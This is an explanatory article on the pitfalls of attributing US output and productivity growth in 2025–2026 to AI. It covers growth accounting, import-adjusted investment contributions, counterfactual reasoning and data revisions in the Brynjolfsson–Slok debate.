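# Pitfalls in attributing national economic outcomes to AI adoption

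## What it means to say that AI caused growth

Attributing a national economic outcome to AI means claiming that a country's output, productivity or employment would have been different without it. Economists, officials and companies have made and disputed such claims since generative AI (software that produces text, code and images on request) came into wide use at the end of 2022. The claims are hard to test because no one can observe how the same country would have fared without AI, statistical agencies do not record which output came from AI, and many other things changed in the same years.

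In February 2026 two economists drew opposite conclusions about AI's effect on the US economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, took this as a visible AI take-off because the country was producing more with hardly any more workers. Within days Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and that he saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation.

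Better data would settle only part of this disagreement, because the phrase "AI caused growth" can refer to different kinds of growth and different ways of causing it.

### Output, productivity and the growth-accounting identity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. GDP grows when an economy becomes more efficient, but also when more people work or people work longer hours. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, so it does not rise just because people work more hours. The US productivity figure that newspapers usually print covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and private households.

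Labour productivity can rise without any gain in efficiency. A workshop that buys each worker a second machine will probably get more from each hour, but it has also had to pay for the machines. Economists call a rise in the capital available per hour worked capital deepening. To separate it from efficiency they use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs. The two measures meet in an identity from growth accounting, a method that dates from the 1950s:

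growth of output per hour = (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour share × growth of labour quality) + TFP growth

The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. Labour quality stands for the skills of the workforce, which statisticians estimate from traits such as age and education.

Suppose capital earns 40 percent of an economy's income and labour earns 60 percent. In one year, output per hour grows by 2.0 percent, capital per hour by 2.0 percent and labour quality by 0.5 percent. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 percentage points of growth, and labour quality for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth, which is calculated by subtraction and not observed directly.

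Now suppose that a boom in data centres lifts the growth of capital per hour to 3.0 percent, so that the capital term rises to 1.2 points. If the new servers are as productive as other capital, output per hour grows by 2.4 percent and TFP growth stays at 0.9 points. If the servers stand idle, output per hour still grows by 2.0 percent, but TFP growth falls to 0.5 points. The capital term is 1.2 points in both cases because it reflects how much capital firms installed, weighted by what capital normally earns, and not what the servers achieved.

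The actual American figures have similar proportions. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in private nonfarm business grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. Capital deepening accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that, labour quality for 0.4 and TFP for 0.8 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). From 2007 to 2019, productivity grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year, with 0.7 points from capital deepening, 0.3 from labour quality and 0.6 from TFP. According to the bureau, TFP combines the effects of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources and other factors, so even this figure doesn't isolate the contribution of technology, let alone that of AI.

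### Building AI, using it and expecting it

AI can move national output through three channels, and they leave different traces in the data.

The most visible way AI can add to growth is through investment in data centres. A company's spending on the building and its servers counts towards GDP, minus the value of anything imported, whether or not the servers are later put to good use. Estimates of how much this adds vary widely, with Goldman Sachs at the low end putting it near zero for 2025.

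AI adoption, the use of AI in producing other goods and services, raises output when workers such as programmers or claims handlers get more done in an hour. Most of that gain should appear as TFP growth. However, Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, suggests that AI tools which help novices catch up with experienced colleagues could show up in the statistics as better labour quality. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series they mostly would not, because the bureau's labour quality index tracks only the age, education and sex of the workforce. If a 25-year-old graduate becomes faster with AI, the index does not change, and the gain is counted in TFP.

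Output can also respond to what people expect of AI. Investors bid up the shares of companies they think will profit from it, shareholders feel richer, and some of them spend more. If shareholders as a group spend an extra three cents a year for every extra dollar of wealth, a $1 trillion rise in share values adds $30 billion a year to consumption, or roughly 0.1 percent of American GDP. This can happen even if AI has not made any worker more productive, and a fall in share prices would reverse it.

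Much commentary mistakes evidence for one channel for evidence for another. The Decoder, a technology news site, raised this objection to Brynjolfsson's argument, noting that strong GDP growth could come from spending on AI infrastructure rather than from gains in using AI. Wording can also blur the distinction. When American productivity rose at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported that it did so "as businesses invested heavily in artificial intelligence". Both things happened, but "as" suggests that the investment caused the rise in productivity.

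Software spending can be misread in the same way. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software investment as a proxy for AI adoption, and that this investment has grown very fast. Even so, it notes, TFP growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The proxy is also loose. The bureau's tables show that the stock of software capital grew by 10.6 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than the 7.3 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 but slower than the 13.9 percent a year in the 1990s, before generative AI was available.

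It is also a mistake to conclude from a missing productivity effect that AI has done nothing to the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026), examines the building of AI separately from its use. It found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply and that adoption was spreading quickly, though most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity appeared small so far. But data centres had driven up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, software prices had risen too, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. By the middle of 2026, AI was visible in the inflation figures, where Slok had seen no sign of it in February. Much of that effect came from building AI, so it is little evidence of whether the firms that use AI have become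 more efficient.

### Accounting contributions and causal effects

An accounting contribution is the amount that one spending category or industry adds to GDP growth in the national accounts. If GDP grows by 2.5 percent and data-centre investment makes up 0.5 percentage points of that growth, its accounting contribution is 0.5 points. AI's causal effect on growth is the difference between actual growth and the growth that would have occurred without AI. Growth without AI is the counterfactual, which can't be observed, so any causal claim requires an estimate of it.

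Subtracting AI's accounting contribution from total growth leaves 2.0 percent, but the economy would have grown by that much without AI only if nothing else had taken the place of the data centres. Some of the electricians, generators and credit that went into them would have gone into housing or factories, and the technology companies would have spent part of the money on other products. With weaker demand, the central bank might have set lower interest rates, encouraging other investment. These responses make the causal effect smaller than the accounting contribution. The causal effect can also be larger, for instance if AI helps banks and retailers produce more, because national accountants record that output under banking and retail.

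Growth accounting shares this limit. Sytsma compared 2010–2019 with the period from 2023 to mid-2025 and found that capital deepening had risen from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. One would expect a wave of AI investment to produce this rise, but the business cycle, shifts between sectors and changes in measurement could have produced it too, so Sytsma calls the comparison "descriptive, not causal".

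The obstacles to finding a causal effect are the same for AI as for more familiar questions. Suppose someone wants to know whether going to a gym lowers blood pressure and finds that members have lower readings than non-members.

- **Confounding.** Gym members may earn more than other people, and higher earners may also eat better and see doctors more often. Income is then a confounder: it moves with membership and separately affects the outcome. Changes in immigration could play a similar part in the American productivity figures. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that if unauthorised immigrants drop out of the benchmark data while they go on working, the estimates will be biased. An undercount of hours would raise output per hour on paper, with no help from AI.
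- **Selection bias.** People who join in January have often already resolved to get fit, and some would have become healthier without a gym. In the same way, firms that take up AI early may be better managed than those that wait, and would have pulled ahead anyway.
- **Reverse causation.** Healthy people find exercise easier, so good health can lead to membership. A firm with booming sales has money to spend on AI, and its growth then explains its adoption.

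A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. If a gym opens in one town but not in another, researchers can compare how average blood pressure changed in each. Fixed differences between the towns cancel out, and so does any shock that affects both equally. The method assumes that average blood pressure would have changed by the same amount in both towns if the gym had never opened. It also measures only the difference between groups, so it would miss an effect of AI that reached every industry equally.

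An instrumental variable is a source of variation in adoption that affects the outcome only through adoption. Suppose an employer gives out free gym memberships by lottery. Winning makes people more likely to go to the gym, and should not affect their blood pressure in any other way. If winners' blood pressure ends up 2 points lower on average than losers', and winning raised attendance by 40 percentage points, the estimated effect on those who went because they won is a reduction of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. If winning also leads people to take up cycling, the estimate is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the gym attendance data.

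Both methods need many people, firms or industries to compare. A claim about the whole American economy concerns a single case.

### The US productivity record

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimates that American labour productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, once the swings of the pandemic had passed. If that difference lasted ten years, GDP per person would end up about 7 percent higher. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the recent average (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

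Quarterly headlines make productivity growth look much more dramatic. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the same bureau's figure for that quarter alone as an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. The pace seldom lasts that long. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent, but it grew only 1.9 percent over the year.

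The 2.1 percent figure for productivity growth is likely to change. The bureau published its third-quarter figures on November 5, 2026. On November 24, the Commerce Department put GDP growth for the quarter at an annualised 4.3 percent (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter, revised data shows*), 0.9 points above the first estimate (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*). That revision adds a little over 0.2 percent to the quarter's output, which would lift productivity growth over the year to perhaps 2.3 or 2.4 percent if hours worked stay as reported. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) also raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and by March 2026 the figure was 1.6. Such revisions are a sizeable fraction of the 0.7-point acceleration that people are trying to explain.

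The timing of that acceleration suggests that AI did not cause all of it. It began in mid-2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, and Syverson points out that AI investment was still small relative to the economy at the time. Carollo and colleagues also judge that the acceleration probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. AI could still be contributing now, and Syverson thinks it becomes a more plausible driver the longer the faster growth lasts.

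Another country is not a ready-made counterfactual either. British output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over the same year to the third quarter of 2026, more than the American figure, as output grew by 2.0 percent and hours fell by 0.5 percent (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, *Q3 2026*, 2026). But British firms use AI too, so British growth doesn't show how America would have grown without it. Britain's national statistics office had also just adopted a new way of counting hours, which gives faster measured productivity growth than the old one.

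## AI spending as a share of GDP growth

Economists disagree about how much AI spending contributed to American growth in 2025, with estimates ranging from none of it to almost all of it. Most of them used the same official data, but they differ on which purchases to count as AI, whether to subtract imports and which months to look at. The headline figures are all accounting contributions, so even a correct one doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without AI.

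### How an imported server enters GDP

Measured by expenditure,

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment covers buildings, equipment, software, research and development, housing and changes in inventories. C, I and G include everything Americans buy, wherever it comes from, so statisticians subtract imports to take the foreign goods back out. A company that buys a $3 million server from Taiwan raises I by $3 million and M by $3 million, and GDP stays where it was. The import does not make the economy smaller. It just cancels an entry that did not belong there.

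A data centre is partly imported and partly produced domestically. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that bringing one Nvidia server rack with 72 AI chips into operation in the United States costs about $4.5 million. The rack itself costs $3.0 million, and the rest goes on electrical systems, cooling, the building, land and other items.

Suppose the rack is imported and everything else is American, so that the import share is two thirds. The $0.12 million spent on land doesn't count toward investment or GDP, because buying an existing plot produces nothing. Investment rises by about $4.4 million, imports by $3.0 million and GDP by $1.4 million. Looking only at investment would overstate the contribution to GDP threefold.

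The true import share is hard to measure. Nvidia designs its chips in America, Asian firms make most of them, and other companies assemble the servers in Asia, Mexico and the United States. Part of the price of an imported server rack is therefore income for an American designer. That income should enter American GDP as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not capture all of it. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

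The contribution of AI investment to GDP growth also depends on how much the investment changed from the year before, not on its level. In a $30 trillion economy, a rise in import-adjusted AI investment from $100 billion to $250 billion adds 0.5 percentage points to that year's growth. If investment stays at $250 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth. This is why Goldman Sachs expects the boost from AI to fade even though it thinks building AI infrastructure will take decades. 方 (2026) reports in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* that the bank forecasts capital spending by the largest cloud companies will peak at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the last quarter of 2026.

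### Estimates for 2025

The most quoted estimate came from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Furman compared investment in information processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports, with total GDP growth in the first half of 2025. These two categories made up only 4 percent of GDP but 92 percent of its growth. Everything else added just 0.1 percent at an annual rate.

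Carpinelli and colleagues made this subtraction. It reduced technology investment's contribution to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than a percentage point to almost 0.3 points. The adjusted contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that technology investment accounted for an average of around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give a share closer to 15 percent. They also cite the research firm Evercore ISI, which got similar results for the first half of the year and calculated that the share would have been 70 percent without the adjustment.

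They conclude from this that AI had not replaced the American consumer as the main source of growth, since consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points in the same three quarters. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison overstates consumers' contribution because their figures still include imported phones, clothes and cars.

Carpinelli and colleagues made a second calculation from the production side, using value added, which is an industry's output minus the goods and services it bought from others. The value added of all industries sums to GDP. Three technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 percent of growth over the half-year. Part of the gap between 20 and 40 percent arises because the two figures cover different periods. Over the first half of 2025, import-adjusted investment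 accounted for about 28 percent of growth.

The production method also counts what data centres sell, which investment figures omit. At list prices from October 2025, the $4.5 million rack rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million to run. When consumers or foreign companies buy that computing power, it adds to GDP directly. When an American carmaker buys it as an input, it is not counted separately. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most of this computing power currently goes to final users, so they expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. However, about half of their 40 percent came from computer systems design, an industry that includes many ordinary IT contractors.

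Goldman Sachs gave the lowest estimate. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* quotes the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, as saying that much of the investment "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP" but adds little to America's. A few months earlier, Hatzius's team had put the measured effect at $45 billion since 2022, or 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the team thought the real figure was more than three times as high, because official statistics don't count some of what AI companies produce.

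Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that the zero estimate is incomplete even on the official data, because it omits buildings and equipment other than computers and overlooks that national accountants treat some spending on AI services as investment. In the worked example, the contribution is zero if an economist counts only the imported rack, but $1.4 million if they also count the building, wiring and cooling. Morningstar's estimate for 2025 is 0.4 points, or 0.6 after correcting for what it considers an undercount of IT equipment.

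Another widely repeated figure, 39 percent, comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) counted hardware, software, research and development, and data centres. Gizmodo gives the 39 percent as a share of growth in the third quarter of 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with the other data. GDP grew at an annualised 4.3 percent that quarter, and 39 percent of that would be 1.7 points. According to the Bank of Italy paper, information processing equipment and software added 1.3 points to the growth of private fixed investment, which is less than a fifth of GDP. That is under 0.3 points of GDP growth, and research and data centres could not plausibly supply the rest. The share fits the first three quarters of 2025 much better. Growth then averaged 2.5 percent, and 39 percent of that is about 1 point, roughly what one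 would expect if imports are not subtracted.

### The Federal Reserve staff method and the figures for 2026

The most transparent method is the one that Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, published as a note by staff of the Federal Reserve Board. They add the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripherals, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. For each category the calculation is roughly

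contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth over the quarter × 100

where the 4 turns a quarterly rate into an annual one. A category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows by 10 percent in a quarter contributes 0.01 × 4 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.4 points. The full formula has a second, usually small, term to account for compounding.

The import figures also need adjusting, because some imported computers are household laptops, which do not count as investment. The official tables do not separate these, so Soto and colleagues scale down the trade figures by the share of capital goods in total trade in capital and consumer goods. If servers make up a larger share of computer imports than capital goods do of imports in general, which seems likely during a data-centre boom, this method subtracts too little for imports and overstates AI's contribution.

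The estimated net contribution varies widely between quarters. Axios reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the investment categories added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026 the net contribution was 0.73 points out of 2.1 percent growth. An earlier version of that estimate, which Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reproduces, was 0.63 points out of 1.6 percent. The figures differ because the Commerce Department later revised the underlying data.

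Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes for the blog Econbrowser, has made simpler calculations for the rest of 2026 that set investment in information equipment and software against imports of computers and semiconductors. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) shows that the two roughly cancelled out except in the second quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that they were again about equal in the third quarter after the Commerce Department raised its estimates of both.

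Yet in November 2026 Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributed about 1.3 points of roughly 2 percent cumulative growth over three quarters to AI investment, or about 1.7 points at an annual rate. Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026) gives contributions of 0.8 points from information processing equipment and nearly 0.6 from software, before subtracting imports. Apollo's total is close to gross figures like these and far from Chinn's, so it probably does not subtract imports either. It does not contradict what Apollo's Slok wrote in February, which was about productivity rather than spending.

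| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution | What it counts | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, reported by Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | Information processing equipment, software | No |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by investment | First three quarters of 2025 | About 20% of growth | Technology investment | Yes |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by production | First half of 2025 | About 40% of growth | Value added of three technology industries | Not needed |
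| Rubinton and Patro | Probably first three quarters of 2025 | 39% of growth | Hardware, software, research, data centres | Probably not |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Gizmodo | 2025 | "Basically zero" | AI investment | Yes |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points, or 0.6 corrected | AI equipment, structures, services treated as investment | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points | Software, data centres, power facilities, computers | Yes |
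| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points | The same | Yes |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Computers and software | Yes |
| Apollo | Three quarters, published November 2026 | 65% of growth | AI investment, mainly software and computers | Probably not |

### No line for AI in the national accounts

The national accounts have no entry for AI, so every row of the table depends on a choice of categories. "Computers and peripheral equipment" includes office computers as well as AI servers, and "software" includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI. Software matters a lot because American companies invest about three times as much in it as in computer hardware, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. In early 2025 it therefore added about as much to investment growth as hardware did, even though it grew far more slowly.

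Wider categories bring in more spending that has nothing to do with AI. Soto and colleagues include power facilities, since data centres need electricity, but that category also covers grid equipment for factories and utilities. They leave out communications equipment, which would capture the networks inside data centres but also mobile phones and broadcasting gear.

Company accounts don't isolate AI spending any better. Amazon spends more on capital than any other technology company, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was warehouses and logistics. On the other hand, when a technology company leases a data centre that someone else built, its capital spending understates how much AI capacity it is adding.

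One way to estimate AI spending is to count only spending above the earlier trend. Epoch AI, a research group, does this for computers and then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment. Suppose companies spent $200 billion on computers in 2022 and spending had been growing by 4 percent a year. On that trend, they would spend about $225 billion in 2025. If they actually spent $350 billion, the method would attribute the extra $125 billion to AI.

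Counting only spending above its earlier trend excludes most ordinary office computers, but it assumes that nothing besides AI pushed spending off that trend. If a company replaced laptops it bought during the pandemic, or stocked up before a tariff, that spending would also count as part of the AI boom. Soto and colleagues expect such estimates to become less reliable over time as these other changes accumulate.

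### Why shares of growth are unstable

Even with perfect data on AI spending, its share of GDP growth can mislead, because the share also depends on how much the rest of the economy grows. Furman's 92 percent corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of growth out of 1.6. If the rest of the economy had added 2 points instead of 0.1, the same AI spending would have made up 43 percent of growth.

The share means little when total growth is close to zero. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment net of imports added almost 0.3 percentage points while GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent, so its share was about minus 50 percent. In the last quarter of the year, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.5 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. The Federal Reserve staff's gross figure of 0.75 points is 150 percent of that growth, and their net figure of 0.14 points is 28 percent.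 In the following quarter, the net contribution was five times as large, but its share rose only to 35 percent because growth had recovered.

AI's share of growth also depends on which measure of growth is used as the denominator. MishTalk, an economics blog, divided a gross AI contribution of 1.52 percentage points for the first quarter of 2026 by four official measures. The contribution equaled 76 percent of GDP growth, 95 percent of growth in final sales (GDP without changes in inventories), 60 percent of growth in private domestic purchases, and 54 percent of growth in private and government domestic purchases combined. Reporting the contribution in percentage points avoids this problem, though the figure still depends on which categories count as AI.

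### What would have happened without the spending

Journalists often turn an accounting share into a cause. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) is more definite in its title than in its text, where AI-related developments "could be driving" about a third of growth. Furman was more careful in an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, separating the "mechanical accounting exercise" from the question of what would have happened without the data centres. Without them, America would have imported fewer chips, and interest rates would probably have been lower, which would have helped property investment. But share prices would also have been lower, and consumers would have spent less. Weighing these effects, Furman guessed that the boom accounted for roughly half of growth. His estimate is not a measurement,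 but unlike the 92 percent figure, it addresses causation.

#### Displaced investment

The pattern of American investment looks consistent with crowding out, in which AI companies draw builders, electricity, chips and credit away from other firms. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while housing investment fell by 3.3 percent, its sixth fall in seven quarters.

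It is less clear whether data centres caused the fall in home building. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data centres "squeezed out home building", whereas Wiseman blamed high mortgage rates. Both can be right only if AI has pushed up mortgage rates or taken builders away from housing. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, sees evidence of competition for workers. He points to widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers and to a fall in building outside data centres since the start of 2025. But he also notes that deportations have reduced the supply of construction workers, which would hurt housing with or without AI. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

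Goldman Sachs found much less crowding out. Its August 2026 study, described in 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), estimated AI investment for the year at nearly $600 billion and the additional displacement of other activity at about $50 billion. Data centres had grown to 9 percent of private non-residential construction, but subsidised factory building was winding down at the same time, which freed up workers. The large cloud companies had also funded much of their investment by buying back fewer shares, and that money would not necessarily have gone into other investment. Goldman and Baker explain the same fall in building differently. If the factory projects were going to end anyway, the decline in factory building should not be attributed to the AI boom.

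#### Interest rates

If the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher because of AI investment, the resulting loss of other investment could, in the extreme case, cancel the whole boost to output. AI would then change what the economy produces but not how much. Morningstar takes seriously the possibility that, until AI raises productivity, its main effect on the economy might be higher interest rates rather than higher growth.

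In 2025, Furman roughly estimated that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices could have made up for about half of what the boom contributed to growth. By late 2026, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had risen by about a percentage point in a year. Baker says the generally accepted view is that AI spending explains most of the rise, but he is not convinced, because investors may instead have come to expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve. The size of the offset depends on which explanation is right.

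#### Share prices and consumption

By contrast, extra consumption by shareholders adds to AI's effect on growth. Chinn cites Bigot and Espic (2026), who estimate that increased wealth accounted for about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025. That is about 1 percentage point of consumption growth and around two thirds of a point of GDP growth, more than Morningstar estimates AI investment itself contributed.

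Only part of the growth that came from rising household wealth can be attributed to AI. Household wealth includes homes and shares in companies that have little to do with AI, and share prices would have moved without it as well. If AI were responsible for half of the gain in wealth, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to GDP growth in this way. The effect also lasts only while wealth keeps rising. Chinn calculates that if wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower.

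#### Purchases ahead of tariffs

The first months of 2025 are an especially poor period for judging AI's effect on growth, because companies were rushing to import goods before tariffs rose. According to a Bank of Italy paper, computer imports grew at an annualised 236 percent in the first quarter and investment in computers at 104 percent. Goldman's economists suspected that companies had bought equipment early to avoid the tariffs. Buying a server in March instead of September raises investment growth early in the year and lowers it later, without changing the year's total.

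Stockpiling also distorts the import adjustment. When a company imports a server and leaves it in a warehouse, the machine counts as an import immediately but goes into inventories rather than equipment investment. Subtracting technology imports from technology investment therefore understates technology's contribution in that quarter and overstates it when the company installs the machine. CEPR, a Washington think tank, notes that businesses built up huge inventories in the first quarter of 2025 and ran them down over the next two. This may help explain why technology's import-adjusted contribution doubled between the first quarter and the second.

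### What subtracting imports leaves out

Some economists think the import-adjusted figures have led people to underestimate AI's effect on the economy. Subtracting imports measures how much of the AI equipment America made, but not how much the boom affected the rest of the economy. A technology company that buys an imported server may add nothing to GDP that day, but it may still raise its share price, bid up the price of electricity and hire electricians, who spend their wages in local shops. Carpinelli and colleagues partly agree. They find that AI investment gave exceptional support to demand, and that much of the demand went to foreign producers.

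How much it matters to subtract imports depends on what companies would have bought instead. Chinn points out that America makes few substitutes for the servers it imports. If AI companies had not bought those servers, orders for American-made hardware would hardly have changed, so in this respect the import-adjusted figure is a good guide. Spending on data-centre buildings and power stations, by contrast, pays American workers and suppliers directly, and their own spending then supports further output.

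Goldman's August study tried to count these indirect effects along with the investment, including displaced activity, extra consumption from share gains, and the strain that higher electricity and other prices put on household budgets. Reports of the result conflict. 财联社 reports that the indirect effects reduce AI's contribution to growth in 2026 by about 0.1 points, while 方 gives 0.1 points as the entire boost. On the second reading, Goldman's estimate for 2026 is far below Furman's "roughly half" for 2025, though both went beyond the accounting. Economists who agree on how to treat imported servers can still disagree widely about how the economy would have performed without them.

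## Which productivity measure, and over which years

Economists use productivity statistics to judge whether firms that use AI get more out of each hour of work, which spending figures cannot show. The answer depends on which measure they use, which years they compare and how many times statistical agencies have revised the data. All three issues complicated Brynjolfsson's February 2026 claim within three months.

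### How Brynjolfsson inferred an AI take-off

The argument rests on a subtraction: productivity growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours worked.

Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its monthly survey of employers against near-complete payroll tax records. In February 2026 this check cut estimated job growth for 2025 by 403,000, to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. But America has about 159 million payroll jobs, so the revision lowers measured employment by only a quarter of a percent and raises measured productivity by about as much.

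For output, Brynjolfsson cited "a 3.7 per cent growth rate in the fourth quarter", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes. That figure was a forecast. Ma wrote that GDP was "tracking" at that rate, meaning that forecasters had estimated it from partial data before the Commerce Department published its first estimate.

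From these inputs, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025. Averaging the quarterly GDP figures and subtracting employment growth gives the same result, though he may have reached it another way. GDP changed at annual rates of −0.6, 3.8 and 4.4 percent in the first three quarters. Adding 3.7 percent for the fourth gives an average of 2.8 percent, and subtracting employment growth of 0.1 percent leaves 2.7. Brynjolfsson compared this with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade and concluded that America was leaving an investment phase, in which firms spend on a new technology with little measured return, and entering a "harvest phase".

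The GDP forecast of 3.7 percent was far too high. The first official estimate, on February 20, was 1.4 percent, and revisions lowered it to 0.5 percent. With the revised figure, the same arithmetic gives productivity growth of 1.9 percent.

Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent was close to the official productivity figure when it appeared. On March 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth at 2.8 percent, both over the four quarters of 2025 and, annualised, for the fourth quarter alone. Less than three weeks later, the bureau cut the fourth-quarter rate to 1.8 percent because, as Haver Analytics' *Productivity Growth* (2026) explains, it had lowered its figure for output growth from 2.6 to 1.5 percent. In May, investingLive (2026) reported a further cut to 1.6 percent. By September, the figure for the four quarters was 2.5 percent.

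Productivity held up better than GDP partly because the official productivity series covers nonfarm business, which excludes government. The federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lowered GDP directly but affected nonfarm business only indirectly. Nonfarm business output grew at an annualised 1.3 percent in the quarter when GDP grew at 0.5 percent.

The growth figure for 2025 also depends on which periods are compared. The 2.5 percent compares the end of 2025 with the end of 2024. Productivity in 2025 as a whole was only 2.1 percent higher than in 2024 as a whole. The year-end figure is higher because it includes more of the rapid rise in the middle of 2025. Brynjolfsson's estimate was close to the year-end figure but more than half a point above the whole-year figure.

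### The sceptics' replies and Furman's change of mind

Slok looked for signs of AI in company accounts as well as in the national data. According to Ma, Slok found none in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large listed companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* questioned whether productivity growth in 2025 was unusual. Using GDP and total hours, it estimated growth of about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. It also noted that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. The gap in 2025 was about 2.1 points, so similar years were common long before generative AI.

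The Decoder pointed out that Brynjolfsson had co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. This is a reason to check the figures, which hold up reasonably well. The argument is weaker when it attributes the faster productivity growth to AI. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, Brynjolfsson himself called productivity metrics "famously volatile" and said that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

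According to Ma, Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics observed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown took this as a sign that AI was contributing a lot. Evidence from a single industry is more informative than a national total, but this industry sells AI as well as using it, so a boom in demand for its products could also raise output per worker. The industry had also hired too many people during the pandemic, as Brown acknowledged.

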